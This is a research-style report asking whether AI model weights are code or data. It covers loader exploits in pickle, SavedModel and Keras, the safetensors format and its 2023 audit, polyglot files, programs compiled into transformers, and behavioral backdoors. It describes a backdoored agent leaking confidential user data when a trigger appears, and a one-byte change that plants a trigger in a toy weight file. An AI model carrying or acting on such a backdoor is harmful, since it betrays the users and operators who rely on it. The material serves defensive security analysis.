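# Should AI Model Weights Be Treated as Code or as Data? Consequences for Security Practice

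## What a model file contains, and what code and data mean

Model weights are the numerical parameters of a machine learning model. During training, an algorithm adjusts them over many rounds until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model. Companies and researchers publish weights for download, often through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models online. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the company's website held about 3.27 million public model repositories in late November 2026.

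Computer security treats code and data differently. A company that receives a program from a stranger may refuse to run it, confine it to an isolated machine, read its source or insist on a signature. The same company accepts photographs and price lists from strangers every day and worries much less. Model weights don't fit neatly into either category. They are a long list of numbers with no instructions in the usual sense, yet they determine what a program does. The same program, byte for byte, can answer questions about medicine with one set of weights and write limericks with another.

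### The parts of a downloaded model

People use "a model" to refer to a bundle of files, the model artifact, which consists of the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer, and any templates and accompanying code. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a typical example. PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-7B Files* lists fourteen files for it. Four hold the weights and take up 14.2 gigabytes. The other ten, including the license and readme, total about 11 megabytes, less than 0.1% of the download.

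| Part | Where it sits in Qwen2.5-7B | What it holds | Instructions or numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | four files, 14.2 GB | about seven billion parameters in named arrays | numbers |
| Configuration | config.json, 680 bytes | the name of the architecture, the number and size of its layers | settings |
| Generation settings | generation_config.json, 138 bytes | how to pick each next word | settings |
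| Tokenizer | three files, 10.9 MB | tables that turn pieces of text into numbers | lookup tables |
| Chat template | inside tokenizer_config.json, 7.1 KB | rules for laying out a conversation as text | instructions |
| Architecture code | absent from the download | the arithmetic to perform with the weights | instructions |

The last row matters most. The configuration file specifies somewhat less than a blueprint would, although Hugging Face's documentation calls it the model's blueprint. Wu (2026) explains in *Hugging Face Model Repositories* that the file for a well-known design gives a name, such as "llama", and some dimensions, such as 32 layers with a width of 4,096. The loader, the software that reads a model artifact and rebuilds the model in memory, looks up that name in a library already on the user's computer and finds the Python code there. The weights come as tensors, which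 are labeled rectangular arrays of numbers. The labels are only conventions until code interprets them. Without the architecture code, a person with all seven billion numbers in the weights would not know what to multiply by what.

Some models do ship with their own Python files, which everyone agrees are code. For example, a researcher who invents a new way for a model to keep track of word order has to supply the code for it, because no library contains it yet. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted 36,697 repositories with custom code among 2,107,935 on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. They include DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025. In such a repository, the configuration file can direct the loader to Python files in the same download. If the user has set a flag named trust_remote_code, the loader runs them with the same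 privileges as any other Python program on the machine.

The chat template, which is easier to overlook, is a small program that turns a conversation into the single stretch of text a language model continues. It adds markers to show where each speaker begins and ends, and different models expect different markers. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* shows the same short greeting formatted for two models, Gemma 4 and LFM2. Each has its own markers around a turn, and LFM2 also requires one at the very start of the text. The template is written in Jinja, a language with conditions and loops that web developers use to fill in pages, and it runs before every reply. Düzgün notes that model-running software written in C++ renders templates in a restricted engine with no Python behind it. A template there can rewrite what the model reads, which attackers have exploited, but it has no direct access to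 the operating system.

A serialization format is the file layout in which a developer stores a model. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) classify these formats by how they represent the model and by how much of it they store. Code-based formats, such as Python's pickle, store program objects directly, and opening the file can run them, while data-based formats describe the model in declarative terms. Self-contained formats hold everything the loader needs to restore the model, while weights-only formats leave the architecture to come from somewhere else. Weights-only storage helps protect against malicious files, but Digregorio and colleagues point out that the user still has to get the architecture code, and an untrustworthy source for that code brings back the same danger.

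This report calls a format passive if its specification gives the file no way to name or run instructions. Safetensors, the format of the four Qwen weight files, is the usual example. GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, is a mixed case. Its specification, which the ggml project maintains, puts the settings, the tokenizer, the tensors and, optionally, the chat template into a single file. The file leaves out the computation graph, the list of operations the model performs, so the program that opens it must supply its own implementation of the architecture. The specification mentions including the graph as a possible future extension.

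Other formats, such as ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel, store a computation graph along with the weights. ONNX, an exchange format, uses mainly a fixed set of mathematical operators. TensorFlow's developers warn against loading untrusted SavedModels. A model file may therefore contain only numbers, numbers with a list of permitted operations, or numbers with arbitrary Python, so a statement about the safety of model files means very little unless it names the format.

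### Code and data in one memory

Instructions and numbers are less distinct than the table above suggests, and have been since the first modern computers. In *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, a 1946 report to the US Army, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann began with two kinds of memory, one for numbers and one for "orders", their word for instructions. They then observed that one memory could hold both if the orders were expressed as numbers and "if the machine can in some fashion distinguish a number from an order". Machines designed this way became known as stored-program computers, and practically every computer today is one.

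Whether bytes are code or data depends on the program or circuit that reads them, not on the bytes themselves. Every GGUF file, for example, opens with the same four bytes, 47 47 55 46 in hexadecimal. A text editor displays them as the letters GGUF. A program that expects a whole number in the usual byte order reads them as 1,179,993,927. An older 32-bit Intel processor, if directed to execute them, would treat them as four valid instructions, which add one to a register, add one to it again, save a second register, and add one to a third.

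An executable is a file whose bytes the operating system loads into memory for the processor to run as instructions. An interpreter is a program that reads another file and carries out the operations it finds there. The Python interpreter does this for Python scripts, which the processor never runs directly. Security people still treat scripts as code, and rightly, because a script determines which operations happen and in what order.

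The processor multiplies by a model's weights but never runs them, so they are not an executable. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, March 2026 guidance from NCSC New Zealand that agencies in the United States, Britain, Japan and other countries also endorsed, warns that attackers can hide pieces of malware among the weights. Even that malware does nothing while the model runs. It becomes a program only when other software gathers the pieces and executes them.

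It is harder to say whether the software that runs a model is an interpreter, with the weights as its script. In the simplest designs, the software performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order whatever the weights are. This suggests that the weights are data, although a very small program is enough to cast doubt on that reasoning. In "mixture of experts" models, the weights also influence which blocks of the network are used.

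### One program, two behaviors

A program might have two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and one stored number, b. It outputs 1 if x1 + x2 + b is greater than 0, and otherwise outputs 0.

| x1 | x2 | Sum with b = −1.5 | Output | Sum with b = −0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

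With b = −1.5, the program computes AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Changing b to −0.5 makes it compute OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, without changing the program's instructions. In ordinary software, a programmer would get the same effect by replacing "and" with "or" in the source, and a colleague would review the edit as a change to the code.

The fixed program also limits what changing b can do. Any b above −2 and up to −1 gives AND, and any b above −1 and up to 0 gives OR. A larger b makes the output always 1, and a smaller one makes it always 0. No value of b gives "exactly one of the two", which would take a program with more stored numbers and a further layer of sums. Changing b also can't make the program delete a file or open a network connection, because the program can only output a 0 or a 1.

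People who consider weights code will stress the first observation and people who consider them data will stress the second, but both are true of the same program. A language model works the same way, with billions of numbers instead of one. The learned function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the weights produce when the model runs. In the one-number program it is AND or OR, and in Qwen2.5-7B it is whatever the model will write in reply to any given text.

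### Loader exploits and behavioral backdoors

An attacker can use a model artifact to target either the machine that opens it or the learned function. Much confusion in public discussion of "malicious models" comes from failing to distinguish these two targets.

A loader exploit is an attack that uses the file format or the loader to run code on the host, the computer where the model is loading or running. It does not depend on what the model has learned, so the weights can be harmless and the model may work as advertised afterwards. The attack usually acts at loading, but it can also act later. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes recent attacks that wait until the model is making predictions and then abuse legitimate functions of the surrounding framework. The attacker gains control of the host within the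 permissions of the user who ran the model. On a developer's ordinary laptop, that can mean access to private files, saved passwords and the company network. As with other software, the remedy is to fix the loader or stop accepting the format.

A behavioral backdoor is a hidden behavior in the learned function that appears only on certain inputs. The input pattern that activates it is the trigger. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, define it for AI agents, meaning language models that take actions through software tools. Write o for what the agent observes, t for the trigger, π* for the agent's normal way of choosing actions and π† for the malicious way. The backdoored agent π then follows this rule:

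π(o) = π†(o) if o contains t, and π(o) = π*(o) otherwise.

The toy program can have one too. With a third input t and a second stored number w, it outputs 1 if x1 + x2 + w·t + b is greater than 0, where b is still −1.5. If w is 0, the program computes AND and ignores t. If w is 2, it still computes AND when t is 0, but when t is 1 it outputs 1 whatever the other inputs are. A tester who never sets t to 1 will see only correct AND outputs. Anyone can spot the trick in this program by reading w, but nobody can do that by eye with seven billion numbers.

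Such a backdoor is stored in the values of the weights, so even a bug-free loader reading a data-only format will load it unchanged. It acts when the model runs and the trigger appears, which may be months after the download. It can change the model's outputs and, through them, affect anything that acts on those outputs.

What a backdoored model can do depends on what people have connected to it. In a chatbot, the result is bad text, which a person may or may not believe. Boisvert and colleagues tested agents in a simulated shop's customer service and on simulated websites, and found that a small number of poisoned training examples was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success when the trigger appeared. However, the backdoor could use only actions that the surrounding software already accepted; any other command would have produced an error. *Agents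 of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists command execution and changes to the agent's memory among the things a backdoor can affect.

An agent with command-line access and a backdoor in its weights can do much of what a loader exploit does. The two differ in how they get their permissions, which in practice determines who can prevent the harm. A loader exploit takes permissions that nobody meant to give the model, while a backdoor uses permissions that someone granted and could have limited. A poisoned chat template fits neither category well, because it changes the model's behavior without changing the weights and may run nothing on the host beyond the template itself.

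### Three views of the weights

People who accept these points still disagree about how to classify the weights. Some consider them code because they determine behavior as a program does, and would treat an unknown model with the same suspicion as an unknown program. Others consider them data as long as the format is passive, and direct their suspicion at loaders, templates and bundled Python. A third group considers them an opaque artifact, meaning a file that determines behavior but that people cannot read and review like source code. This group compares weights to firmware, the built-in software of a device, or to the configuration file for a reprogrammable chip, and relies on testing and on provenance, which is evidence of who made an artifact, from what and how.

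Whether weights are treated as code or data affects specific decisions. An engineer has to decide whether to load a stranger's weights outside an isolated environment, and whether a clean scan or a review is reason enough to do so. A publisher who signs a model has to know what the signature certifies. Someone who finds a backdoor needs to know whether it counts as a vulnerability to report, and to whom. Lawyers face the question when they pick a license or ask whether weights are software under product law. It also arises when a prosecutor wants to charge the person who planted a backdoor under a statute that refers to programs and code.

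## The view that models are programs

The people who maintain the software that runs models state this view most plainly. The security policy for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, has a section headed "TensorFlow models are programs". Its developers reason that because TensorFlow executes models, "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". PyTorch's *Security Policy* for version 2.6.0 has almost the same sentence. TensorFlow's developers tell anyone who must run an untrusted model to do it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine. Apache Spark, a system for processing data across many machines, has a similar document. *Spark ML Model Security* goes further than the other two and says that merely loading a model is "fundamentally equivalent to loading and executing code", in PyTorch and TensorFlow as much as in Spark.

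These maintainers know what their software does with a model file. They also have a stake in whether models count as programs, since the TensorFlow and PyTorch projects use that view to limit what counts as a bug in the framework.

The slogan combines three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that the computation graph is a program, that the loader may run code, and that the learned function is itself a program.

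### Graphs that read files and loaders that run code

Most operations in a typical computation graph are arithmetic, but TensorFlow also has operations that read files, write files or list a folder's contents. According to an older version of TensorFlow's policy, a running graph may read and write files, use the network and start new processes, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process.

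HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), an article by a security company, describes what an attacker could do with a SavedModel. The researchers found that the format can't carry arbitrary Python, because the operation that calls Python is lost when the model is saved, but their attacks didn't need it. One of their models returned the contents of a private file as its prediction. Another added 2 to its input and also wrote a file to disk. They also adapted a popular image-recognition design to leak data in response to particular images.

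*My model is malware to you* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a systematic search of TensorFlow 2.15.0, which found 1,083 functions that persist in a saved model. Twenty of them were enough to build four attacks, including leaking files and giving an attacker a command line. All four rely on the user assuming that a saved graph contains only mathematics. The claim that models are programs is therefore literally true of a SavedModel. It is weaker for ONNX, whose operators are mainly mathematical, and does not apply to a file that has no graph.

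Loaders can also run code because some formats store it in the model file. Spark's model files often contain program objects and processing logic that Spark evaluates while loading. PyTorch's TorchScript format also saves the model's code, so Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-TCHST-301* recommends treating such files as executable packages. HiddenLayer's example is Keras, a library that runs on top of TensorFlow. Keras let developers put any Python function into a model as a "Lambda layer", saved the compiled function in the file and ran it on loading. The file used HDF5, a scientific data format that HiddenLayer considered relatively secure, and the danger came from the functions Keras stored in it.

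### Programs compiled into weights

The more ambitious claim is that the weights themselves are a program. The best evidence for it is that people can write a program and compile it into weights.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns programs into weights for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which work on each position separately. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations roughly correspond to those layers.

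Their main example computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. (Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads, here single letters.) The first of the program's three lines, `is_x = (tokens == "x")`, marks each token with a 1 if it is an x and a 0 otherwise. The second, `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)`, selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third, `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)`, averages the marks over those positions.

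| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the compiled transformer, every position carries a list of 14 numbers that the layers read from and write to. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. One MLP layer acts as a lookup table that reads the token and writes is_x. One attention layer then averages the is_x values. It scores the positions and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Tracr sets the weights so that the current position and all earlier ones get the same high score, while later ones get practically no share. At the third position, x, a and c therefore get a third each, and frac_prevs is (1 + 0 + 0)/3.

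Nobody trains this model. To count the letter a instead, a programmer edits the source and recompiles it, and the results for the same input become 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The software that runs the transformer stays the same. Compilation can also be partly reversed. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) describes a model trained to recover the source from Tracr's weights. It reproduced the program exactly in more than 30% of test cases, and in more than 70% it produced a program that did the same thing.

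Tracr's models are toys, but researchers have since put programs into ordinary language models. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, used formulas rather than training examples to calculate the weights for a circuit that adds, subtracts and multiplies, then grafted it onto IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The models reached 99.17% and 100% accuracy, respectively, on six-digit problems, compared with 42.2% and 61.7% after conventional fine-tuning on 12,800 examples. The circuit's nonzero values amount to less than 0.06% of the parameters, and it never fired in 11,134 checks on text outside its domain. It has the form of a behavioral backdoor, with arithmetic as the special behavior.

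In *LM2*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled one language model into another. They trained a small story generator under restrictions that let a compiler reproduce its arithmetic exactly, and put the result into 40 new layers in front of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The host model still answered ordinary questions much as before, and its first 32 tokens were identical to the original's on 15 of 16 test prompts. The combined model is large, at 18.1 gigabytes.

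Chawla and Dhiman used only layer types that the host model already had, so the additions are ordinary arrays of numbers that a safetensors file could carry. A passive format like this keeps out programs that run directly on the computer, but not programs that run on the transformer.

In other systems, the weights are better described as the computer than as the program. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), by Giannou and colleagues, shows how a 13-layer transformer running in a loop can emulate a simple computer whose instructions arrive as input. In *Loom* (2026), Turkcan built a version with 8 layers and 22 kinds of instruction. A compiler translates C programs into those instructions, and each pass through the network carries out one of them. The weights stay fixed whether the program is a Snake game or a Sudoku solver. The company Percepta has also built a computer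 inside a transformer, which it says runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps (*Field Notes*, 2026).

*Program-as-Weights* (2026) divides the roles differently, using two models that it calls the "compiler" and the "interpreter". The compiler turns a written description of a function into a small set of add-on weights, and the interpreter, a fixed language model, runs them. The add-on weights are the program, and the fixed model's much larger set of weights is the interpreter.

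One objection is that people or other programs deliberately worked out most of these weights, whereas a downloaded model's weights come from training. dimitrisp's *Can You Train a Computer?* describes a case that narrows this difference. Gradient descent, the usual training method, found weights that let a transformer execute programs absent from its training data with more than 99.5% accuracy, although this took "some nudging".

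### When outputs become actions

Another argument for treating models as programs comes from agents, and it doesn't depend on compilers. An agent's software gives the model a conversation and a list of tools. The model might produce a line that names the email tool, with an address and a message. The software then sends the email, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop is the same whichever model it calls, but which emails go out, and in what order, depends on the learned function and the text it receives.

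Security practitioners treat scripts as code for much the same reason. If that reason is enough for scripts, an agent's weights can reasonably be called code too, and weights from an unknown source that have access to a command line deserve about as much trust as a script from an unknown source.

PyTorch's policy already leans toward this view. Its developers consider a model untrusted if its creator or the sources of its training data are unknown, and they cite two papers on data poisoning. A model trained on poisoned data may come in a harmless file, so their concern must extend to what the model has learned. They advise giving a model that will take untrusted input only the permissions it needs.

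However, plenty of data directs actions. An automated purchasing system buys from whichever supplier is cheapest on its price list, but people still consider the list data. Weights are much harder to check than a price list because they contain the rule for deciding as well as the facts, but in both cases the surrounding software limits the harm they can do.

### Whether bare weights are code

The evidence about graphs and loaders does not apply to bare weights. HiddenLayer's attacks used graph operations and stored Python, and none depended on the values of trained parameters. Spark's maintainers make the broadest claim of the three, but they class weights as data when they explain it, saying that model files contain executable structures as well as "data (such as weights and parameters)".

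TensorFlow's developers make a similar distinction. A checkpoint is a file of saved values, often separate from the graph, and they write that the risk of loading an untrusted one "depends on the code or graph that you are working with". In their example, a program builds a file path from text saved in the checkpoint, so whoever made the checkpoint could point the program at a different file. A program that only multiplies the saved values doesn't have this weakness. Names typed into web forms can cause the same problem, and programmers check them for safety but don't consider them code.

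PyTorch's developers recommend distributing a model's weights separately from its Python code. A user can then take the code from a trusted library and only the weights from a stranger, which removes one way for the stranger to run code on the user's machine. This separation would achieve little if weights were simply more code.

The compiled transformers are stronger evidence. They refute the idea that weights can't be a program because they are only numbers, but their implications for ordinary trained models are less clear. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model with Tracr, and RASP can't express the probabilities that language models produce. Chawla and Dhiman did compile a language model, but it was a tiny one they had designed for the purpose, and its stories become inconsistent about their characters within a few sentences.

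Another experiment by Lindner and colleagues suggests that training quickly makes weights diverge from their source code. They used gradient descent to compress the working memory of a compiled sorting program into fewer dimensions. The compressed program still sorted almost perfectly, but it no longer represented the target positions the way the compiler had specified. Weights produced entirely by training may have no source program that anyone could write down.

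A program inside a transformer also can't do more than the transformer can. Qwenputer, one of the projects that Chawla and Dhiman built on, is a complete 32-bit processor compiled into layers added to Qwen3.5-4B. Its output leaves the model as tokens, so it can't open a file on the host unless other software acts on those tokens. It is still a program, just as JavaScript on a web page is still code despite running under tight restrictions, but this limit changes what users need protection from.

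The results on computers inside transformers create another difficulty. Poggio and Buchet (2026) argue in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?* that the transformer is a programmable computer. If so, its input text is arguably the program, as in Percepta's system. Some security practitioners would accept this, since attackers hide instructions in documents that models read. But if every email an agent opens counts as code, the category is too broad to help an engineer decide what to isolate.

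### The case for a cautious label

People who like the slogan can concede most of this and still keep it, because its purpose is to make users careful. Few users will find out whether a download is a SavedModel with file operations, a pickle or a plain list of tensors. Isolating the model is the right advice for the first two and usually takes little effort for the last. TensorFlow's developers say there are currently no good ways to detect malicious models. Options that look safe can also fail. PyTorch's policy called the loader's weights-only mode secure "to our knowledge", but GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a flaw in that mode.

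The label may do little to change behavior. In 2023, HiddenLayer quoted the statement "TensorFlow models are programs" from TensorFlow's security policy, but observed that not everyone would routinely run other people's models in a sandbox. A sandbox also helps with only some of the risks. It can stop a graph from reading a user's private files, but it does little about a backdoored agent that needs access to email and a customer database to do its job. Narrower permissions would help more in that case.

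Switching from pickle to safetensors closes off a common way of attacking the host. Taken literally, the slogan that models are programs could discourage this precaution, because if all models are equally code, switching formats would not improve security. PyTorch's developers avoid this mistake by ranking the formats by risk, with safetensors as the safest, soon after stating that models are programs. They add that the trustworthiness of a model "is not binary".

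## The view that weights are data when the format is passive

People who consider weights data say that loading a model in a passive format is like reading a table of temperatures from a stranger. The temperatures may be false, but a program that only reads numbers won't run anything the stranger chose. The model file holds numbers and labels, and the user's software, which comes from a source the user already trusts, looks up the labels and does the arithmetic. The sender can choose values that produce bad answers, but every instruction that runs during loading comes from the user's software.

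This argument works only if the format allows no instructions, and some older formats that people took for plain data turned out to allow them. Safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022 as an alternative to pickle, is the best test of the argument because the format is simple enough to describe in full.

### An 88-byte model file

A safetensors file has three parts, according to the format's documentation, docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*. The first eight bytes give the length of the header as a whole number, with the least significant byte first. The header is JSON, a common text notation for labeled values. It lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, along with two offsets that mark where the tensor's bytes begin and end, counting from the start of the data area. The data area is the rest of the file and contains only the raw numbers.

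The toy program with a trigger, which checks whether x1 + x2 + w·t + b is greater than 0, makes a convenient example. Its four numbers fit in a 2-by-2 tensor, with the multipliers of x1 and x2 (both 1) in the first row, and w = 0 and b = −1.5 in the second. Saved as 32-bit floating-point numbers under the name "gate", they give this file:

| Position | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | header length, 64 (hexadecimal 40) |
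| 8–67 | `{"gate":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` | name, number type, shape and offsets |
| 68–71 | 20 20 20 20 | four spaces, which round the header up to a multiple of eight bytes |
| 72–75 | 00 00 80 3F | 1 |
| 76–79 | 00 00 80 3F | 1 |
| 80–83 | 00 00 00 00 | w = 0 |
| 84–87 | 00 00 C0 BF | b = −1.5 |

A file for a large language model has the same layout, with hundreds of tensors and billions of numbers.

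None of these fields can hold a command that the loader would run. The number type must come from a fixed list of 20, and the shape and offsets are whole numbers. Tensor names are free text. The header can also carry optional notes, but the loader accepts only text there and only passes it on. Another program could still misuse that text, as in TensorFlow's checkpoint example.

### Why the tensors must fill the data area exactly

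The reference loader, whose source code is in docs.rs' *tensor.rs*, first rejects any header longer than 100 million bytes. It then sorts the tensors by position and checks that the first starts at offset 0 and each later one starts exactly where the previous one ended, which rules out gaps and overlaps. Each tensor's offsets must also match the size implied by its shape and number type. In the example, 2 × 2 numbers of 32 bits make 16 bytes, and the offsets run from 0 to 16. The loader returns an error unless the lengths of the length field, the header and the data add up exactly to the length of the file, which in the example is 8 + 64 + 16 = 88 bytes.

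Early versions of the safetensors loader ignored any bytes after the last tensor. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), an audit by the security company Trail of Bits, showed how an attacker could exploit this. Some formats, including ZIP and PDF, tolerate unrelated bytes at the start of a file, so the auditors could append a second file to a valid safetensors file and create a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. One program could load it as a harmless set of tensors while another loaded it as a backdoored Keras model. The auditors distributed their examples inside the report, which is a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive.

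The loader now rejects trailing data. The limit on header length also restricts a related trick, in which an attacker chooses a header length whose bytes match another format's opening signature. For example, a GGUF file can't pass as safetensors this way because its first four bytes, read as a number, exceed a billion, which is over the limit.

### The 2023 audit and the format's current home

Hugging Face commissioned the audit with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and Stability AI, which makes image generators. Two consultants spent a week on it in March 2023 and reported ten problems, three of medium severity and none of high severity. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, but acknowledged that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. The auditors were more critical. They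 wrote of "significant flaws" and rated the library weak on data handling, arithmetic and documentation, though strong on memory safety.

A passive file can still be ambiguous, according to one of the audit's lesser findings. If a header lists the same tensor name twice, the reference loader rejects the file, but Python's standard JSON reader keeps the last entry and a popular Go reader keeps the first, so two programs could load different weights from the same file. The auditors recommended replacing JSON with a custom binary layout and adding a signature and version number at the start. The developers improved the documentation, but the current format includes none of these changes.

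By late April, the developers had resolved nine of the ten findings. The tenth concerned empty tensors, which the format has to allow because PyTorch produces them. One of the nine concerned the script that converts old PyTorch files to safetensors. It read the old files with unrestricted pickle loading, so a malicious file could run code on the machine doing the conversion. The fix only added a warning and a confirmation message. In February 2024, HiddenLayer described how to hijack Hugging Face's online conversion service through the same kind of loading, as Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) recount in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*. In both cases the danger came from reading pickle. HiddenLayer, which otherwise argues that models are code, wrote that safetensors allows safe loading "to the best of our knowledge".

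The audit is now more than three years old, and the code has changed. For example, the developers have added number types smaller than a byte, so the size check that the auditors reviewed in bytes now works in bits. The loader also fails to enforce at least one rule in the documentation. The header is required to begin with an opening brace, but the developers have commented out the line that checks for it, so the loader would accept a header that starts with a space. This looks harmless, but a new audit should look for such discrepancies.

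On April 8, 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation rather than Hugging Face now owns the trademark and repository, though two Hugging Face employees still lead daily work. Hugging Face describes safetensors as the default format for distributing models on its site, and safetensors developers are working with PyTorch's so that PyTorch itself may use the format to save models.

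### How widely people use it

Estimates of adoption range from 6.6% to 41%, largely because researchers have counted different things. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, counted model files. Casey, Damian and colleagues counted commits (saved changes to a repository), and Siddiq and colleagues reported a share of models.

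| Study | Denominator | Safetensors |
|---|---|---|
| Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, October 2024 | 22,834 model files in 4,023 Hugging Face repositories | 9,368 (41%) |
| Casey, Damian and colleagues, January 2025 | 4,889 commits | 418 (9%) |
| Siddiq and colleagues, 2026 | models, with no count given | 6.6% |

The 6.6% figure is hard to trace and too uncertain to rely on heavily. Siddiq and colleagues attribute it to their own results and to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), but give no count or date for it. Laufer and colleagues collected metadata on 1.86 million models, but they mainly measured how licenses, languages, tasks and documentation change as people adapt one model into another.

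The commit figure doesn't measure the share of models, since one repository can have dozens of commits, but it is more informative about who did the work. Of the 418 commits that added safetensors files, 95.7% accepted a conversion proposed by Hugging Face's tool. In that sample, at least, the platform drove the change and authors mostly agreed to it.

A better count would also need a better denominator. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found 2,669,509 public repositories on Hugging Face on February 28, 2026. Hugging Face's announcement six weeks later mentions "tens of thousands of models" in safetensors, which, taken literally, would be less than 4% of that total. But many repositories contain little or nothing. Of the 1,935,844 at least 180 days old, Wu and colleagues found that only half held 300 megabytes or more. For security, the most useful number would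 be the share of downloads in each format, since a pickle file that nobody opens does no harm.

### A claim that testers can break

The data view makes a testable claim about software. Given any file, the loader either returns the arrays that the header describes or reports an error, and it does nothing else. A single file that makes the loader do anything else refutes the claim. This claim replaces the advice "Do not run untrusted models," which is sensible but untestable.

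Testers can look for such a file systematically. The Trail of Bits auditors wrote programs that generated random tensors, saved them, loaded them again and compared the results. They also found that the library's existing tests, which exercised over 87% of its lines, rarely included malformed files. Unlike a warning to be careful, the loader could be fixed when the auditors found a file that broke the rules, and the fix protected everyone who updated, whichever models they downloaded.

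The claim is practical to test because the loader is small. Its main source file has fewer than 900 lines before the tests begin. PyTorch's developers say that their restricted pickle loader, which researchers have bypassed, has a "significantly larger surface of attack". They also call safetensors the most restricted format in what it supports. The guarantee requires this restriction, since a format that could save any Python object would have to let files refer to Python objects by name.

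A format is not passive just because it uses JSON or another text notation. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in tools that restore complete models, some from JSON descriptions, and were advertised as secure. Each vulnerability allowed arbitrary code execution. They conclude that the file format can't guarantee secure loading. This is right for complete models, because their files have to describe what the program should build, but too pessimistic for bare tensors. If the loader is correct, a tensor format can guarantee that reading the numbers runs none of the sender's code, though the user still needs the rest of the model.

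### Where the architecture code comes from

The main objection to the data view is that a passive format does not protect users who download safetensors weights and then run a Python file from the same stranger. They have to trust the Python file instead of the weights file.

Defenders of the data view can accept this and point out that separating code from weights is worthwhile. Architecture code is ordinary source code, which people can read, test and patch, and far fewer people need to write it. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 on Hugging Face, many of them from outside developers. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but usually not its architecture, so one reviewed implementation can serve most of them. Without the separation, a careful user would have to review code from each publisher.

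Most Hugging Face repositories already work this way. Only 1.74% ship custom code, and more than two million don't, but those that do include many of the newest designs. Siddiq and colleagues found that the number of new repositories with custom code rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba both released major models. On two smaller platforms, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, every repository needed custom code, so the reply doesn't help there.

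The same researchers read developers' discussions of the trust_remote_code flag. Some developers asked for a model's custom code to be moved into the official library so that they could leave the flag off, which is consistent with the data view. Others thought the flag only gave permission to load metadata. A passive weight file offers these users little protection, because they may unknowingly allow a stranger's code to run.

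Relying on a few libraries also concentrates risk, since a flaw in a popular one exposes everybody who uses it. Still, software security has familiar remedies for this problem, such as code review, pinned versions and prompt updates, while nobody has comparable methods for reviewing two million sets of weights.

### What the loader does not check

The data view does not cover what the learned function does. In the 88-byte file, w is 0 and the program computes AND. Changing the byte at position 83 from 00 to 40 makes w equal to 2, and the program then outputs 1 whenever the trigger is present. The header and file length stay the same, so the loader accepts both versions. The auditors pointed out that it also accepts unusable values, such as infinities and "not a number", and the developers responded by documenting this behavior.

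Publicity for the format can obscure this limit. Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) says that the move "minimizes security risks associated with model architectures and execution". Safetensors files don't contain the architecture, and the format doesn't affect what happens once the model is running. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed machine learning practitioners and found that security-oriented wording strongly affects how safe they feel, so some readers will probably believe this claim. They might then expect the format to protect them from the changed byte at position 83, which it can't do.

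## The view that weights are opaque artifacts, like FPGA bitstreams and firmware

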